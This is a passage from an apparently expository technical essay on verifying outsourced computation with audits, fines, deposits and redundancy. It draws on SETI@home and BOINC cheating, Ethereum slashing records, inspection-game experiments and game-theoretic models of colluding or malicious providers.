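| Design | Who can expose a false approval | When the collusion stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The client reruns some approved results | The client | The client happens to rerun other results |
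| Anyone may challenge, as in opML | Any outsider that reruns the job | Nobody else checks in time |
| One randomly drawn verifier, as in Proof of Sampling | That verifier, if it is independent | The draw picks a colluder |
| A vote by randomly drawn verifiers, as in VeriLLM | An honest majority of the group | Colluders hold most of the places |
| Two providers, with no audit if they agree | Either provider | Both collude |
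| A cryptographic proof of every answer | Anyone who checks the proof | Nobody else checks the proof |

Planted errors give a lazy verifier a reason to work, but they don't expose a verifier that favors one provider. It can report every planted error and approve only its partner's false results, and its record will look perfect. Hiding the providers' names doesn't prevent this, because the partner can tell the verifier which jobs to approve.

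## What happens when providers do not maximise profit?

SETI@home's volunteers received no money and paid for their own electricity, so a provider interested only in profit would never have joined. Yet about a million people were taking part at the project's peak, according to *SETI@home* (2025). Some cheated, although they had no money to gain by it.

Providers can depart from the model of a profit maximizer in at least four ways, and a fine works differently on each:

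- A provider may make an honest mistake. A fine gives it a reason to be careful, but some mistakes will still happen.
- A provider may ignore small losses. The client can then raise the fine until the loss is large enough to notice.
- A provider may want something that the model leaves out, such as status. The client has to include it in the calculation.
- A provider may want to do harm. A fine then only limits how much harm it can afford.

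### Cheating for status

SETI@home's website ranked volunteers by how much computing they had contributed. The rankings led some people to buy powerful computers with several GPUs just for the project, and others to fake their results. Biersdorfer (2001) reported in *The Search for E.T. Yields Earthly Cheats* that people appeared to have tampered with fewer than 1% of the work units, and that the cheats seemed to want only a high ranking.

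Although the amount of cheating was small, David Anderson, the project's coordinator, estimated that in some months half of the project's resources went into finding cheats. The project could cancel a cheat's account, but the cheat had put down no deposit and could open another.

In 2005 SETI@home moved to BOINC, a platform that many volunteer projects share. BOINC sends each job to two unrelated computers and brings in a third if their results disagree. *BOINC* (2019) explains that volunteers receive credit only for results that pass this comparison. Credit works like the reward R in a payment scheme. A volunteer who cares only about their credit ranking is rational in the usual sense, but seeks credit instead of money, and the client controls that credit.

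A volunteer could still earn credit by guessing if nearly every job had the same answer, as when testing whether large numbers are prime. BOINC's remedy is to have the program return extra output that depends on its intermediate results. This is a simpler version of the inner-state hash that Belenkiy and colleagues proposed.

Running every job twice halves the project's capacity, so BOINC also offers adaptive replication. The server counts how many results in a row each computer has got right. Once the count passes a threshold, the server duplicates only some of that computer's jobs, and the share falls towards zero as the count grows. *BOINC* reports that this can keep the error rate low even with malicious volunteers. If the server duplicates one in twenty of a trusted computer's jobs, the project needs 1.05 runs per job instead of two. But if that computer started returning only bad results,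 the server would accept an average of 19 of them before the first comparison. A project with millions of similar jobs can tolerate these errors more easily than a client with one very important job.

*SETI@home* attributes wrong results to cheating, but also to bugs in particular versions of the program and to hardware errors from overheating and overclocking (running a chip faster than its rated speed).

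### Honest mistakes

A BOINC volunteer whose computer makes a mistake loses the credit for one job, but a provider in a scheme with fines loses money for the same mistake. This differs from a false alarm because the test has correctly detected a wrong answer.

If an honest provider gets a share e of its answers wrong, it loses an average of ae(R + F) per job. In the opening example, the client audits one ten-dollar batch in ten and the fine is $50. A provider with an error rate of 1% therefore loses six cents a batch, which it can afford out of a profit of $4.

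However, mistakes often come in clusters. If a wrong setting spoils a hundred batches before anyone notices, the client will audit about ten of them. The provider then loses $600, which is its profit on 150 batches.

Ethereum has the longest public record of such fines. Each validator is backed by a deposit, traditionally 32 ether, which the network slashes if the validator signs contradictory messages, such as votes for two versions of the same block. This test leaves very little doubt about whether an offence took place. *Ethereum Proof-of-Stake Consensus Layer* (2023) counted 248 slashings up to 15 May 2023, 230 for contradictory votes and 18 for proposing two blocks at once. The network identified about 81% of the offences within ten slots, or two minutes.

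Figures from Rated, a site that tracks validators, add up to 573 slashings, some as recent as March 2026:

| Size of operator | Slashed in the last two years | Slashed since the start |
|---|---|---|
| More than 5,000 validators | 1 | 243 |
| 1,000 to 5,000 | 20 | 20 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 50 | 60 |
| 10 to 100 | 9 | 23 |
| Solo stakers | 62 | 227 |

Rated doesn't give causes, but Kraken (108), Bitcoin Suisse (99) and Ankr (50) account for 45% of the total. Two of the largest incidents were reportedly accidents. In February 2021, the network slashed 75 validators run by the company Staked because of a technical issue. The Block's *Seventy-five Eth2 validators got slashed this week due to a bug* (2021) put the loss at about 18 ether, then worth $30,000. Kraken bought Staked later that year, which probably explains why Rated dates Kraken's typical slashing to February 2021.

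In September 2025 a maintenance mistake at Ankr started a second copy of validators that were already running, and the two copies signed conflicting votes. SSV Network, whose software ran the first copy, counted 39 slashed validators in this incident. Ankr shut down the affected machines within half an hour of the first alarm. EthStaker's *Mass Slashing Event 10 Sep 2025* (2025) also attributes the slashings to operator error rather than the software. One of the validators lost 0.3 ether, or about $1,300, according to CryptoSlate's *Ethereum slashing wipes funds of 40 validators punished for double-signing*. That is about 1% of a 32-ether deposit.

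At least one slashing did come from an attack. In April 2023 a validator's operator exploited a flaw in software that many validators use to obtain blocks, and took about $25 million from automated traders. The validator signed two conflicting blocks in the process, so the network slashed it, but the penalty was a tiny fraction of the gain.

Ethereum tries to distinguish accidents from attacks by how many validators offend together. Each slashed validator loses a small part of its deposit at first, then a further share that depends on how much other stake is slashed around the same time. Under the current rules, if 1% of all stake is slashed in one period, each offender loses roughly a further 3% of its deposit. If a third is slashed, each offender loses everything. eth2book.info's *Part 2* explains that the developers started this further penalty at a third of its current level and raised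 it in steps, to be more lenient while people were getting used to the system. No validator had to pay it while it was being raised.

A client that buys computation could copy this rule, but it would work less well. A bug in a popular software library could make many honest providers fail together, and they would then pay heavier fines than a lone saboteur.

One benefit of honest mistakes is that they give verifiers errors to find. If a check costs $6 and 1% of results are wrong by accident, a $600 bounty for each error found covers the average cost of checking, even when nobody cheats.

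### Losses too small to notice

A fine that makes honest work only slightly more profitable may not be enough, for the same reason that Chen and colleagues criticize rational proofs in which a wrong answer costs the provider very little. The client can add a safety margin M to the spot-checking condition:

a(R + F) ≥ Δ + M.

In the opening example, the provider saves $5 by running the small model and the client audits 10% of batches. A fine of $40 would make the provider indifferent between honest work and cheating. The actual fine of $50 makes honest work more profitable by an average of $1 a batch. If the provider ignored differences of less than $2, the client would need a fine of $60.

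Inattention can also help the client. A provider that could gain a few cents by cheating may not bother to write the software for it. But this protection can disappear quickly, since one person can write a cheating program and give it to others. SETI@home had this problem with a modified program that skipped the computation.

Economists have studied how people respond to fines in inspection games, in which one player decides whether to break a rule and the other decides whether to pay for an inspection. The provider and verifier play the same game when neither can commit to a strategy. In equilibrium, as in the earlier example with a fixed bounty, a larger fine leads to fewer inspections but does not reduce offences.

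In two laboratory experiments, Rauhut and Junker found that the level of punishment affected offenders as well as inspectors (*Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, 2009). They attribute this to limits in how people learn and make decisions. A fully rational offender would expect the inspector to inspect less often after the fine went up, and would offend as often as before.

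Nosenzo, Offerman, Sefton and van der Veen compared fines with bonuses for good behavior in *Encouraging Compliance* (2014). In theory, fines should reduce offences in their game and bonuses should not. The fines worked as expected, and the bonuses had a much more positive effect than predicted.

Both results are encouraging for a client that relies on fines and rewards, but the players were people making a limited number of decisions for modest sums. A company that answers a million queries a day can measure how often it gets audited and adjust its software to match, so it may behave closer to the equilibrium than a person in a laboratory does.

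### Providers who want wrong answers

A malicious provider values the wrong answer itself, so the client can't rely on making honest work more profitable. But the client can refuse to hire a provider that can't cover the next fine. To stay in business, a malicious provider must then earn enough from its other jobs to pay the fines for the wrong answers the client catches.

Belenkiy and colleagues turn this into a limit on the damage. Let p again be the chance that the client catches a wrong answer, and let y be the share of the provider's answers that are wrong. The provider receives R for every job except those on which it is caught, when it loses the payment and pays the fine. Its balance doesn't fall over time as long as

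R − yp(R + F) ≥ 0.

Belenkiy and colleagues write the fine as F/R = k/p, where k is a deterrent factor that the client chooses. The condition then becomes

y ≤ 1/(p + k).

If a share g of all providers are malicious and each job goes to one provider, the client accepts a wrong answer with probability at most g(1 − p)/(p + k). The table shows the limits when a quarter of providers are malicious and the client catches one wrong answer in ten.

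| Deterrent factor k | Fine, as a multiple of the price | Largest share of a malicious provider's answers that can be wrong | Largest share of all jobs on which the client accepts a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 100% | 22.5% |
| 2 | 20 | 48% | 10.7% |
| 5 | 50 | 20% | 4.4% |
| 10 | 100 | 10% | 2.2% |

The first row uses the smallest fine that meets the cost-free condition for a single provider. At this level, a rational provider has no reason to cheat, because the fines for cheating would cancel out its payments. A malicious provider would also break even, so it can send only wrong answers indefinitely. The client therefore needs a much larger fine to limit sabotage than to prevent laziness.

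These limits leave out computing costs. Suppose an honest answer costs the provider 0.8 times the price, a made-up one costs nothing, and the provider has to cover its costs from its earnings. With a fine of 50 times the price, at most 4.7% of its answers can then be wrong, rather than 20%. This lower limit does not apply to an attacker that can cover its computing costs with money from elsewhere.

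### Forcing the client to recheck

Random audits give an attacker no way to waste the client's time, because the number of audits doesn't depend on the answers. If the client compares several providers' answers instead, colluders can force recomputations and cover the fines from their other rewards. Belenkiy and colleagues also put a limit on this attack. If the colluders make up a share g of all providers and the client hires m providers per job, they receive an average of gmR per job as a group. Each disagreement costs them R + F. They can therefore afford to force a recheck on at most a share

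gm/(1 + F/R) = pgm/(p + k)

of all jobs. With g = 0.25, two providers per job and a fine of 50 times the price, this is about 1%.

Hiring five providers per job instead of two cuts the chance that colluders hold every place from 6.3% to 0.1%. But it raises the share of jobs on which colluders can force a recheck to about 2.5%, since they earn more and appear in more groups.

### Attackers who accept the loss

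All of these limits are averages over many batches. An attacker willing to lose its whole deposit doesn't have to stay solvent. If the client catches one wrong answer in ten, it will accept an average of nine before the attacker's first fine. If each batch pays $10 and the fine is $500, the attacker collects $90 for those nine batches and then loses $500. Its net loss is $410, or about $46 for each wrong answer the client accepted.

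If the client expels a provider after one offence, the attacker can return under a new name with a new deposit, so the size of the deposit determines the cost of sabotage but doesn't limit the amount. With a hundred names, the attacker would get about 900 wrong answers accepted at a cost of about $41,000.

A patient attacker can do even better by working honestly until an important batch arrives. If it corrupts only that batch, it has a 90% chance of escaping detection, and its expected loss is $51. Raising k from 5 to 10 would roughly double this loss but leave the chance of escape at 90%. To lower that chance, the client has to check important jobs more often than ordinary ones, preferably before it uses the answers.

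### The BAR model

Some models include several kinds of participant from the start. *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services* (Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues, 2005) classes malicious participants and broken machines as Byzantine and honest participants as altruistic, and assumes that the rest are rational.

Aiyer and colleagues used the model to build a backup service in which members of a group, such as the students in a dormitory, store copies of each other's files. The service works without any altruists if at most (n − 2)/3 of its n computers are Byzantine and the rest are rational, so a group of eleven computers can tolerate three Byzantine ones.

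Signed messages provide proof of the most obvious offences. If a computer signs a promise to store a file and later signs a reply containing the wrong data, the two messages prove that it broke its promise. Silence is harder to punish, because the others can't tell whether a computer failed to send a message or its accuser is lying. The protocol therefore lets each computer refuse service to one that doesn't send what it should, and impose extra work on one that replies late. It also balances the work that different messages require, so that no computer saves effort by falsely reporting a delay.

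This guarantee depends on several strong assumptions:

- A trusted authority decides who may join and gives each member a single identity. Aiyer and colleagues did not design the service for open networks.
- Rational members don't collude. The model counts colluders as Byzantine, so a group of eleven fails if four members form a cartel, even if all four only want to save money.
- Rational members expect the largest possible number of Byzantine members and the worst possible behavior from them. They also value the service so highly that they won't accept any added risk of failure.

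The third assumption avoids a problem much like the verifier's dilemma. Many steps in such a protocol matter only if somebody fails, so a member that expected no failures would save money by skipping those steps.

The prototype handled 15 requests a second and could back up 100 megabytes to ten computers in under four minutes. That is acceptable for backups, but a client is unlikely to want to run a large language model on eleven machines to get one answer. The client could instead use such a network as the referee, which only has to hold the deposits and rerun one disputed step.

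### Equilibria that withstand groups

*Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory* (Abraham, Dolev, Gonen and Halpern, 2006) extends the Nash equilibrium to a robust equilibrium. In a robust equilibrium, no group of up to c players can gain by changing their strategies together, and up to t other players can't make the rest worse off, whatever they do. A Nash equilibrium is the special case with c = 1 and t = 0.

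Several of the schemes for two providers fail against either a malicious provider or collusion. Honest work is an equilibrium in the contract that Pham and colleagues study, but both providers pay the fine if their answers differ, so a single malicious provider can send a wrong answer just to get an honest partner fined. The bounty scheme of Belenkiy and colleagues avoids this because the client recomputes the job and fines only the provider that was wrong. But two colluders still earn more under that scheme by cheating together.

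This kind of robustness protects the players' payoffs. It guarantees the client a correct answer only if the client is one of the players and a wrong answer would lower its payoff.

Robustness also requires many participants. Abraham and colleagues study when the players in a game can replace a trusted mediator by exchanging messages. Their most general method needs more than 3(c + t) players to withstand c colluders and t malicious players, so two colluders and one malicious player require a group of at least ten. Smaller groups can sometimes replace the mediator, but only with further assumptions, such as known payoffs and a way to punish anyone who deviates.

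### Attackers who fear exposure

Aumann and Lindell's *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (2007) considers attackers who are willing to cheat in any way but don't want to be caught. A company that would lose its customers if it were caught might behave like this. The protocol must expose an attempt to cheat with at least a fixed probability, called the deterrence factor, but it doesn't have to prevent every attack.

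One of their protocols lets two parties compute a result from their private data. The first party prepares several scrambled copies of the program. The second picks one copy to use and asks the first to unscramble all the others. If the first party tampers with one of two copies, it has a 50% chance of being caught. With ten copies, the chance is 90%, but preparing them takes about five times as much work. Making detection almost certain this way would take far more copies.

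Random audits give a similar guarantee. If a trainer corrupts one of 1,000 training stages and the verifier reruns 50 at random, the verifier has a 5% chance of catching it. The covert model doesn't specify how much a trainer loses by being caught, so the designer has to judge whether a 5% chance is enough to deter it. It probably isn't if the trainer can return under another name.

Later protocols give the honest party a certificate of cheating that anyone can check. A smart contract could seize a provider's deposit on receiving such a certificate, so even an anonymous provider would have something to lose.
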